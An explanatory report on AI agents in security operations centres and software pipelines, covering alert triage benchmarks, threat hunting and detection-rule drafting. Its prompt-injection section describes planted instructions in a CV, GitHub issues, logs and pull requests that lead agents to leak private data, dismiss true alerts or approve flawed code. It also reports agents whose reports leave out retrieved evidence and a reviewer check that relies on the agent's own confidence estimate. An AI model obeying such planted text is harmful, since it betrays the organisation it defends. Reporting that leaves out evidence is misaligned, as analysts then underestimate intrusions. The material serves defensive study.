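# AI Agents in Security Operations Centres and Secure Software Development: Attack Surface and Assurance

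## Security operations, software delivery and where AI agents enter

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for attacks and responds to them, together with the systems the team uses. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Software development has its own security work, usually in a different department. Developers and security engineers check code as they design, write, test, release and maintain it, a practice called the secure software development lifecycle.

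Organisations now use AI agents in both security operations centres (SOCs) and software development. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as log searches or shell commands, to complete a task. In a SOC, agents investigate alerts and hunt for intruders. In software development, they review code, sort bug reports and repair vulnerabilities. In both settings, much of the text an agent has to read comes from strangers, some of whom are attackers, and the agent often holds credentials that an attacker would like to have.

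### One alert, from log entry to containment

Suppose an attacker tries one common password on several hundred accounts at a company, a technique called password spraying, and gets into one. The company's sign-in service logs the time, username, network address and browser name for every attempt. The attacker supplies the username and can forge the browser name, so part of the log is text the attacker wrote.

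The entries then flow into the security information and event management (SIEM) system, the database that collects logs and raises alerts from them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that a SIEM must first reconcile formats, since one product may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". It then compares the entries with rules and a baseline of normal activity. A rule for this case might raise an alert when one address fails to sign in to fifty accounts within ten minutes and then succeeds.

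A first-tier analyst, often a junior one, picks up the alert and decides whether to dismiss it or escalate it for deeper investigation. This first decision is called alert triage. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how analysts compare the alert with other information, such as reports of known attackers and the importance of the affected machine. Here the analyst might check whether the employee is travelling. If the sign-in still looks wrong, the case goes to a second-tier analyst, who reconstructs what the intruder did with the account and perhaps finds a new mailbox rule that forwards invoices to an outside address. Staff then contain the intrusion by revoking the account's credentials, deleting the rule and blocking the address. After that they remove any other foothold and restore what the intruder damaged.

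Most alerts never get that far because most are false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real attacks are so rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day has ten real ones. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will pass about 1,000 false alarms to the analysts, so about 99 in every 100 alerts they see are harmless. Analysts are then tempted to dismiss alerts faster, which raises the miss rate, the share of attack-related alerts that the SOC wrongly dismisses.

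Analysts are also short of time. Kohgadai (2026) reports in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average (the median is nearer 45) and that the average organisation leaves roughly 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Kohgadai directs product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work and benefits if security teams are seen as overloaded. Still, the backlog is the main reason SOCs are interested in agents.

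An agent can enter at any step after the logs arrive:

| Step | Job an agent can take over | What it must read | Access it needs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draft and tune SIEM rules | Logs, past alerts, threat reports | Log search; write access to rules if it deploys them | Which events raise an alert |
| Triage | Dismiss or escalate | The alert, related log entries, suspicious emails | Read access to logs and mail; permission to classify alerts | Whether a person ever looks at the event |
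| Investigation | Reconstruct the intruder's actions | Logs from many systems, files, case notes | Broad read access across the company | The case record and the proposed response |
| Containment | Isolate machines, block traffic, revoke credentials | The findings of the case | Administrative rights over machines, accounts and firewalls | Live systems |

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which is already on sale, classifies emails that employees have reported as suspicious. It needs permission to read security data and email content, and to manage alerts. These permissions are modest compared with those needed for containment. But even without being able to change anything on a machine, a triage agent can still do real damage by dismissing alerts about real attacks.

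### One code change, from pull request to release

A widely used open-source library, for example, keeps its code in a public repository, where users report bugs by opening issues, which are public discussion threads. Anyone can propose a fix by submitting a pull request, which is a proposed code change. A pull request contains the changed lines, a title, a description and any comments people add underneath, and a stranger may have written all of it.

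The pull request triggers the build pipeline, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), an automated system that tests, builds and releases software when someone submits code or comments. The pipeline starts a runner, a temporary machine that downloads the proposed code, installs the packages it depends on, compiles it and runs the tests. Some jobs also need tokens, credentials that let a program act on a service, for example to write to the repository or publish a package. A sensible configuration keeps powerful tokens away from jobs that handle a stranger's code, but not every project is set up this way.

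A maintainer then reads the change, asks for corrections, and either rejects it or merges it into the main code. Tests help only up to a point, since a change can pass them all and still contain a security hole. At release, the pipeline builds the package and uploads it to a public registry with a publishing token. Other companies' pipelines may download the new version within minutes, without anyone there reading it. Attackers therefore prize publishing tokens, since a single stolen one can let them put malicious code on the machines of everyone who installs the library.

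| Step | Job an agent can take over | What it must read | Access it needs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue and pull request | Sort bug reports, write a fix | Issues, comments, existing code | Read access to code; permission to label issues and propose changes | Labels, comments, proposed code |
| Build and test | Explain failed tests, look for flaws | The changed code, test output, files from other packages | A shell on the runner, with any tokens the job holds | Files on the runner and anything the tokens permit |
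| Review | Comment on a change, approve it or repair it | The changed lines, title, description and discussion | Read access to code; permission to comment and sometimes to approve | Whether a flaw enters the main code |
| Release | Write release notes, start publication | Merged changes and their descriptions | In the riskiest set-ups, the publishing token | The package that users install |

After release, the cycle starts again with vulnerability reports. An agent that repairs a vulnerability must read the report, usually runs the code to reproduce the fault, and submits its repair as a new pull request.

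### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. For security purposes, it is more useful to examine the parts of such a system individually, because an attacker can target each one separately.

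An AI agent is built around a model that takes in text and produces text. The model's instructions are the standing text from the developer or owner that describes the job, plus the current task. Its tools are programs that search a SIEM, open a file, run a command or post a comment. The model cannot run these itself, so it writes a request, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe the resulting process as a continuous loop of planning, acting and reflecting.

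Memory holds a record of the current task and, in some products, notes that carry over to later tasks. For example, an agent might store an analyst's remark that alerts from a certain test server are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a false entry can keep influencing an agent long after its source has disappeared.

An agent's credentials determine what it can reach. Microsoft's agent for triaging alerts about leaks of sensitive data can run under its own identity or that of the employee who sets it up, and Microsoft recommends giving it its own. An agent that uses a senior engineer's account may inherit years of accumulated access that it doesn't need for triage.

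SOCs used automation long before AI agents. Platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) run playbooks, which are scripts that staff write in advance for particular events. For the password-spraying alert, a playbook might look up the address in a list of known attackers and, if it finds a match, lock the account and open a ticket. The playbook follows the same procedure every time. An agent could instead search the account's activity, find the forwarding rule, and then look for the same rule in other mailboxes, even though nobody had planned that search. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a product that works this way, running log searches and refining them as it goes.

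Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a security vendor's guide, contrasts playbooks, which tend to fail silently on cases their authors did not foresee, with agents, which attempt those cases but sometimes reach wrong or unrepeatable verdicts. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that a badly configured playbook can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and cut off legitimate users. One advantage of playbooks is that they do not interpret sentences, so a sentence in a log entry cannot instruct them to act differently.

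### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Because models interpret sentences, they are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker makes a model act for them by planting instructions in text it reads as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives an example from outside security. A recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text. It predicts each token, a word or fragment of a word, from everything that came before, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

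Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so the data can never run. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its owner's instructions or by marking outside text as untrusted. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do.

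Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers confuse the two and then dismiss prompt injection as something that merely embarrasses the model vendor. Some writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, count a user's own malicious input as "direct" prompt injection. In a SOC or a build pipeline, the agent's user is usually honest, and the hostile text arrives in a log entry, an email or a pull request.

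Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these capabilities closes that route. The agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data, or through a link that a user later clicks. In Willison's example from software development, a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, let an agent read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could plant instructions in an issue and collect the private data from a public pull request.

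SOC agents meet the first two conditions almost by definition, because their job is to search confidential records for traces left by attackers. Whether they meet the third depends on their tools. An agent that can visit a suspicious web address, or query an outside service about it, can send data out.

The test covers only theft, which leaves a serious gap for defenders. An attacker can also plant a sentence that persuades an agent to dismiss a true alert or approve a flawed code change. This attack sends no data outside the organisation and requires only untrusted content and an agent with the power to make the decision. David C suggests a broader test that covers both cases by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

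### How many organisations use agents

Kohgadai reports that in Prophet Security's 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, 40% ran AI in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it and 4% had no plans to. Prophet Security has an obvious interest in showing wide adoption, although it hired the research firm ViB to run the survey. "AI in the SOC" can also mean tools much simpler than an agent. Among the teams that had deployed AI, 57% still had a person review every verdict.

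Two surveys from the SANS Institute, which sells security training, also find wide use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) had 444 respondents and was sponsored by Horizon3.ai, a security vendor. It found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them outside one, which suggests analysts consulting a chatbot more than a SOC delegating decisions. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports active use of AI in cybersecurity at 78%, up from 50% a year earlier, with 27% of users describing their deployment as mature. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, so this survey is not fully independent of that company's numbers.

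ETR (2026), a market research firm with no SOC product to sell, provides a better comparison. It surveyed 517 security-focused technology leaders and asked specifically about agents. Among respondents, 37% had deployed agents for cybersecurity tasks or were actively testing them, up from 27% the year before. Prophet Security's equivalent figure, which combines deployment, evaluation and piloting, is 96%. Evaluating a product is a looser category than testing one, and the samples differ, but most of the gap probably arises because Prophet Security asked about "AI" and ETR asked about "agents".

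Estimates of adoption depend on how agents are defined, even within one firm's work. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* quotes a survey by the analyst firm Gartner in which 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response. Yet in June 2026 Gartner put the market penetration of "AI SOC agents" at 1% to 5%, according to Dropzone AI, a vendor of such agents. This narrower category covers stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools. AI assistants inside existing products, which Gartner counts separately, stood at 20% to 50%. ETR's 37% is probably the fairest single figure for agents in security work, though it includes tests.

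Good numbers for software development are scarcer. Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security*, from a company that sells security tools to developers, reports that 20% of organisations have adopted agentic frameworks. This category includes systems that can act on build pipelines, but the report does not show how many organisations have connected one to a pipeline.

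## How a triage agent investigates an alert and decides

### One investigation, step by step

An alert often contains very little information. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a small triage agent and gave it a two-word alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and half an hour of web server logs. They made up the alert, but the logs came from a recorded attack. The agent works through the logs in steps that are easy to follow.

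Ordinary software first runs a fixed overview search, which counts the events and lists the most common alert types and the busiest addresses. The model reads this overview with the alert and chooses what to look for next. It can pick up to four searches from a prepared list, write one database query of its own and search the sign-in records for keywords such as "failure". The software checks the queries, runs them and returns a few rows from each. In a separate call, the model condenses the evidence into a summary. In a final call, it reads only that summary and either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round of searches. In one run, the records showed 286 failed logins for a single user, "daryl", all from one address. The verdict was malicious, and the agent recommended resetting daryl's password.

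When Eilertsen and colleagues gave four models only the alert and the overview, without the searches, none of the 400 runs on the attack logs ended in a verdict of malicious. With the searches, the models were right in between 81% and 100% of runs on the same logs.

In a working SOC, each search often depends on the one before it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026) built an agent during 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC. For an alert about an outside address, the agent checks whether threat-intelligence services list the address as malicious, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. That search returns only a network address, so the agent looks up which device was using that address at the time, and then who owns the device. If one search returns nothing, the agent can't run the searches that depend on it. On 12 of the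 108 tickets in the study, lookups came back empty and an analyst had to identify the device, the user or the payload by hand.

The analysts in that SOC made the final decision on every ticket, so they could fill such gaps themselves. An agent that dismisses alerts on its own has no analyst to do this, so it has to judge whether it has searched enough.

### Five designs on the same alerts

Models judge alerts well when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave several models alerts and the matching recordings of network traffic. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 96 and 31 correctly.

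*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to find the evidence themselves. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, takes four days of logs recorded on a network under a staged attack and replays them into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raise alerts. The agent receives one alert at a time and nothing else. It can fetch related alerts, search for a username or address, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and look up a machine. It then has to escalate or dismiss the alert and give a reason. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 were attack-related and 1,022 were benign.

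Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search tools:

| Design | How it reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass (Direct-Prompt) | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% | 1 |
| Step-by-step search (ReAct) | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | about 52% | 15 |
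| Majority vote (Self-Consistency) | Runs three separate step-by-step investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-review (Self-Refine) | Investigates and decides, then criticises and revises the decision | about 51% | 65 |
| Checking questions (Chain-of-Verification) | Investigates and decides, then writes and answers questions that test the decision | 70.2% | 69 |

(The two approximate miss rates, and most of the last column, follow from other totals that Tsegai and colleagues publish.)

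The simplest design, a single pass, did best, with an F1 score of 0.744 compared with 0.371 to 0.625 for the others. The F1 score combines recall (the share of attack alerts that the agent escalates) and precision (the share of escalated alerts that are real). It is twice their product divided by their sum, and a perfect agent scores 1. Extra computation didn't help. The designs cost between 1.6 and 10.7 cents per alert, and the one that used checking questions processed the most text but had the worst miss rate.

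Most of the missed attacks were detectable, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs. All five missed the other 26.

### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

The benchmark keeps a transcript of every investigation, 6,235 in all, and the transcripts point to three failures.

Agents treated empty searches as proof that an alert was harmless. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But a search may return nothing because the agent chose the wrong search term or too short a period. The habit is hard to spot because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

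This also partly explains why more searching did not help. The step-by-step agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. When it did find records, it judged them about as well as the single pass did. On the 120 attack alerts where both designs found something, the single pass escalated 85 and the step-by-step agent 79. These are correlations, and some alerts may be harder both to find records for and to judge.

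Reviewing a decision made it worse more often than better. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while the checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In both designs, the model can still see its earlier reasoning when it re-examines a decision. In 74 of the 95 decisions that self-review changed, the agent had found no new records and had only read the old ones differently. Self-review mostly turned dismissals into escalations, raising false escalations from 8 to 65, whereas the checking questions led the agent to drop correct escalations, reducing the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

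The agents investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Dismissals should get the more thorough investigation, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but may never see a dismissed one. The agents made roughly the same number of searches before either decision, and in four of the five designs fewer of those searches found anything before a dismissal. The step-by-step agent averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

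### AIDA's four roles and its ledger

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent to avoid these failures. AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) divides the work among four roles. The Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing its evidence. The Executor, ordinary software with no model, runs the searches. The Adversary challenges the verdict, and the Judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searches. An investigation can have up to three rounds, with five searches in each.

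The roles share a ledger that holds the alert, the search results, the proposed verdicts and the challenges. New entries go at the end, and no role can alter or delete an old one. A later round can therefore change the verdict without losing the evidence behind the earlier one.

The Executor records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run. The Strategist has instructions to treat an empty search as inconclusive and try other terms or a different time period. If the Adversary objects that particular evidence is missing, the Judge can send the Strategist back to look for it.

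The Strategist and Adversary are kept separate to prevent the damage that self-review did. The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, so it cannot just follow the same line of thought. It also has no power to decide. When Tsegai and colleagues removed the Judge and let the Adversary decide, false escalations on a sample of 300 alerts rose from one to nine.

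The Judge must also have more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. A dismissal requires either a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless or an alert with no sign of attack tools or abnormal behaviour. In the test, AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one.

In one investigation, the alert reported a successful login to an employee's mailbox. The Strategist found seven successful logins from the same internal address within three minutes and proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95, because the pattern looked like a script. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same traces. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

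On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack-related ones (3.1%, 95% confidence interval roughly 1.5% to 6%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts and reached an F1 score of 0.958. It caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five earlier designs had missed. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, about as much as the checking questions.

### How far to trust the 3.1%

The debate between AIDA's roles contributed less to its low miss rate than the design suggests. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times in the main test, each time changing a false escalation to a correct dismissal, so its review reduced false alarms but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never ordered a second round of searches, so the step for gathering missing evidence did not affect the result.

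On the 300-alert sample, the Strategist working without the Adversary or the Judge processed less than a fifth as much text as the full system and scored an F1 of 0.917, against the full system's 0.952. The sample is too small to show that this difference is real. Most of the improvement over the five earlier designs therefore probably comes from the Strategist's instructions and the Executor's tidier records. The instructions warn that, for scanning attacks, the alert text may be the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have given it an advantage.

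The test also covers a very narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an attacker guessing the names of hidden web pages and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. Three came from scanning for other services, and two from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the other five.

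A simple playbook would have done better on this sample. Two of the SIEM's web-server rules raised 220 of the attack alerts and no benign ones, so a playbook that escalated every alert from those rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and made no false escalations. A SOC would first have to notice this pattern, and it would not hold for other attacks. The benign alerts are also narrow, with three rules raising 981 of the 1,022. ALERT-BENCH is therefore better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how well AIDA would do elsewhere.

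A second, smaller test used recordings of a different staged attack, which included password cracking and data theft. About 20 of the 337 alerts came from the attack. AIDA missed one of them and scored an F1 of 0.927. The miss was a variant of the earlier problem. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted this weak evidence.

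The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 score on the 300-alert sample when it used Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, but scored 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size. A SOC that changes its agent's model should therefore treat the result as a new agent.

Testing on recordings is normal in this field. Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of the 87 core studies in their survey used real SOC alerts or a working deployment. The recordings behind ALERT-BENCH date from 2022 or earlier, so they contain no attacker who writes into the logs to mislead an AI agent.

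### Agents that are too suspicious

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the security vendor Fluency Security, describe an earlier system that also divides triage among several roles. One agent matches the alert to a workflow, such as one for new user accounts or logins from two distant places. Other agents gather the evidence the workflow requires, and a last one writes the report. If any workflow calls for escalation, the whole alert goes to an analyst. Many of the criteria are fixed in advance, much as in a playbook. For example, CORTEX always escalates when an established user removes a sign-in method.

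Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs, which cover a wider range of alerts than ALERT-BENCH. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, CORTEX raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. Wei and colleagues do not report a miss rate, so it is unknown whether CORTEX misses more attacks than AIDA.

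The small agent built by Eilertsen and colleagues called benign activity malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini, the only model to get every attack run right, labelled all 100 of its benign runs "uncertain". An agent that never clears an alert saves analysts little work, even if it catches every attack. The test also covered only one attack.

Several other studies found agents that were too suspicious, whereas the five designs in ALERT-BENCH were not suspicious enough. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave models blocks of system logs and asked whether they showed an attack. On one set of recordings, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 145 benign blocks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116.

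*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. From operational records, the paper estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. The agent's investigations were weaker than its verdicts. In the attack cases, it found only 41.9% of the facts that experts had marked as requiring a search beyond the alert itself.

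Some of this suspicion comes from a lack of local knowledge. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that their agent labelled 40 of the 108 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of the 40 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same rule, which detects a tunnelling service that can expose a private machine to the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no tool that could provide this information.

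Whether an agent tends to raise false alarms or miss attacks thus depends on the model, the instructions and the alerts, so a SOC cannot assume that its own agent will err on the side of caution.

### Base rates and staffing

About 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH were attack-related, far more than in a real SOC. AIDA escalated 96.9% of the attack alerts and 12 of the 1,022 benign ones, or about 1.2%. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts in a day and 10 were attack alerts, AIDA would, at the same rates, escalate 9.7 of those 10 and about 117 of the 9,990 benign ones. Only about 8% of the alerts it passed to analysts would be attack alerts, compared with 94.8% in the benchmark. The lower share of attacks alone would reduce its F1 score from 0.958 to 0.14.

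The same calculation gives very different workloads for other error rates:

| Source of the error rates | Real alerts escalated (of 10) | Benign alerts escalated (of 9,990) | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass in ALERT-BENCH | 6 | about 10 | 38% |
| AIDA in ALERT-BENCH | 9.7 | about 117 | 8% |
| Amazon's agent, from Begimher and colleagues | 9.7 | about 2,660 | 0.4% |
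| Experienced analysts, from Begimher and colleagues | 8.5 to 9 | 2,000 to 3,000 | under 0.5% |

These rows can't be used to rank the agents, because the tests used different alerts. Begimher and colleagues built their benign cases to look suspicious, while most benign cases in ALERT-BENCH were routine events such as successful logins. The benign alerts in a real SOC would probably fall somewhere between the two.

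At AIDA's rates, the SOC would have about 127 escalated alerts to investigate each day. Kohgadai gives 75 minutes for a thorough investigation, so investigating all of them would take 159 hours, or about 20 eight-hour shifts. In the university SOC, the two analysts who used the agent most typically closed a ticket in 8 to 10 minutes with its help. If each of the 127 alerts took 10 minutes, they would fill fewer than three shifts. One of those analysts gave 15 minutes as the usual time without the agent, and at that rate checking all 10,000 alerts by hand would take more than 300 shifts. AIDA would cost about $1,100 a day to run.

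For staffing, then, the false-escalation rate matters more than the F1 score. Each extra percentage point adds about 100 cases per 10,000 alerts, or 16 shifts at 75 minutes per case. Without its Judge's 31 corrections, AIDA would have escalated 43 of the 1,022 benign alerts, which corresponds to about 420 false escalations a day instead of 117.

The SOC would also need people to check what the agent dismisses. At a miss rate of 3.1%, AIDA would wrongly dismiss a real alert about once every three days, among nearly 9,900 dismissals a day. One intrusion often raises several alerts, so the SOC may still catch the intruder after AIDA misses one of them. But AIDA did worst on the rare kinds of attack alert, and for these the SOC may not get another alert that exposes the intruder. Random spot checks are a weak safeguard at these rates. If analysts rechecked 1% of the dismissed alerts, or about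 99 a day, they would find a missed attack roughly once a year.

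## Threat hunting, detection rules and automated response

A triage agent only handles intrusions that have set off a detection rule. To find the others, analysts search the logs without waiting for an alert, which is called threat hunting. They also write new detection rules so that the SIEM raises an alert if the same activity recurs, and they decide how to respond to confirmed intrusions. Vendors now sell agents for all three jobs.

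### Hunting without an alert

A hunter usually starts from a suspicion, for example that someone has stolen administrator passwords, and looks for the traces such a theft would leave. There may be nothing to find, and the hunter has no clear point at which to stop looking.

Models do well at log searches when someone else supplies the questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 31 questions about two recorded attacks from a public training exercise by Splunk, a maker of SIEM software. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with the logs and 50.0% without them, so it had probably seen many of the answers in training. Claude Fable 5's result is more convincing, at 88.4% with the logs and 14.6% without. But for 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received the answers to earlier questions, so they usually knew what the investigation had found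 so far.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents without giving them questions to answer. It uses recordings of 106 real attack procedures on Windows machines, with the times shifted and the names disguised. In each test, the agent writes its own queries to search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw log records. It has to submit the exact time of every malicious event, without knowing how many there are.

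Five models hunted through 26 simulated campaigns: GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No run by any model found every malicious event. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every tactic. A tactic is a type of attacker goal, such as stealing credentials or moving to another machine. Opus 4.6 met this threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models met it for none.

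A model could find half the events in five tactics but under 4% overall, most likely because a few techniques produce most of the malicious events. If so, the 3.8% understates how well the agents would do in a SOC, where a hunter who spots one sign of password theft has a lead on the intruder, even after missing hundreds of other entries from the same tool. The result by tactic is a fairer measure, but it is still poor.

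Another weakness is that Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, detection rules in a widely used open format. A SIEM running the same rules would presumably have raised alerts for many of these events without a hunt. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents find what existing rules miss, which is the main reason to hunt.

Kumar is also the chief executive of Simbian, which sells an autonomous SOC platform. In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* he argues that models need added tooling to defend a network, and Simbian sells such tooling. The company also ran a wider test of 11 models, limited to 50 queries per hunt. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events at $17.98 a run, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19. Some articles give a figure of 46% for Opus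 4.6, but this is a separate "coverage" score, not the share of events found. Some models stopped well before their 50th query because they judged the hunt complete, much as the triage agents in ALERT-BENCH stopped after an empty search.

### Newer models and missing logs

Simbian tested models that were available in April 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these newer models on a related task. The benchmark contains 56 attacks reconstructed from published reports and hidden in generated logs of normal activity. Fewer than 0.07% of the log records belong to an attack. The agent starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity. It has to work out what the intruder did and cite the log records that prove it. The comparison of models used ten of the 56 attacks.

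With all the logs available, GPT-6-Astra's searches returned enough evidence to prove 80.3% of the intruder's provable actions. The searches required of every agent on the three leads would alone have proved only 16.4%. The 80.3% score is far better than any result in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, but the task is easier because one of the three leads is real and the agent doesn't have to flag every event. The score also counts all evidence the searches returned, even if the model never identified it.

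The agents left much of the evidence they retrieved out of their final reports. Across eleven models and seven log settings, their searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions on average, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. An analyst who reads only the report could therefore underestimate how far an intruder got.

The seven settings imitate SOCs that collect or keep different logs. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the network logs and kept those from individual machines, the share of actions that reports properly supported fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, although the remaining logs could still prove them. Newly supported actions offset most of this loss. In one case, the intruder had placed a malicious page on a web server, and the server's own logs showed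 which program created it. The agent found those records when it had all the logs. When it had fewer, it searched for a web log that had been removed and missed those records, although they were still available.

No agent can make up for logs that a SOC has deleted. When the SOC kept logs for only limited periods, 65.3% of the intruders' actions were provable, compared with 97.3% when it kept everything.

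### Drafting, testing and tuning a rule

Agents can draft detection rules from a threat report or an attack they have just observed. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a system by Schwartz and colleagues that turned threat reports into candidate rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. Most of the candidates compiled into queries a SIEM could run, which shows that their syntax was valid but not that they would catch an attacker.

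Willem Berroubache describes a fuller process in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, which covers a system in a telecom operator's 5G core, the central part of its mobile network. A conventional anomaly detector first scores the network data and passes only unusual samples to the language models. A triage agent then checks whether the pattern is new. If it is, a detection-engineering agent writes a rule and test cases. In Berroubache's sample request, the agent has 90 seconds, and the rule may flag at most 0.5% of harmless activity.

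A reviewer agent then approves the rule, rejects it or sends it to an analyst. Its criteria are written as ordinary code, so the same proposal always gets the same decision. They cover how much customer traffic a mistake could affect, how confident the proposing agent is and whether staff can reverse the change. Berroubache's illustrative policy requires a confidence of at least 0.7 to deploy a rule and 0.9 to contain a threat. However, the proposing agent estimates both its own confidence and the traffic at risk, so two of the main checks rely on the agent they are meant to check.

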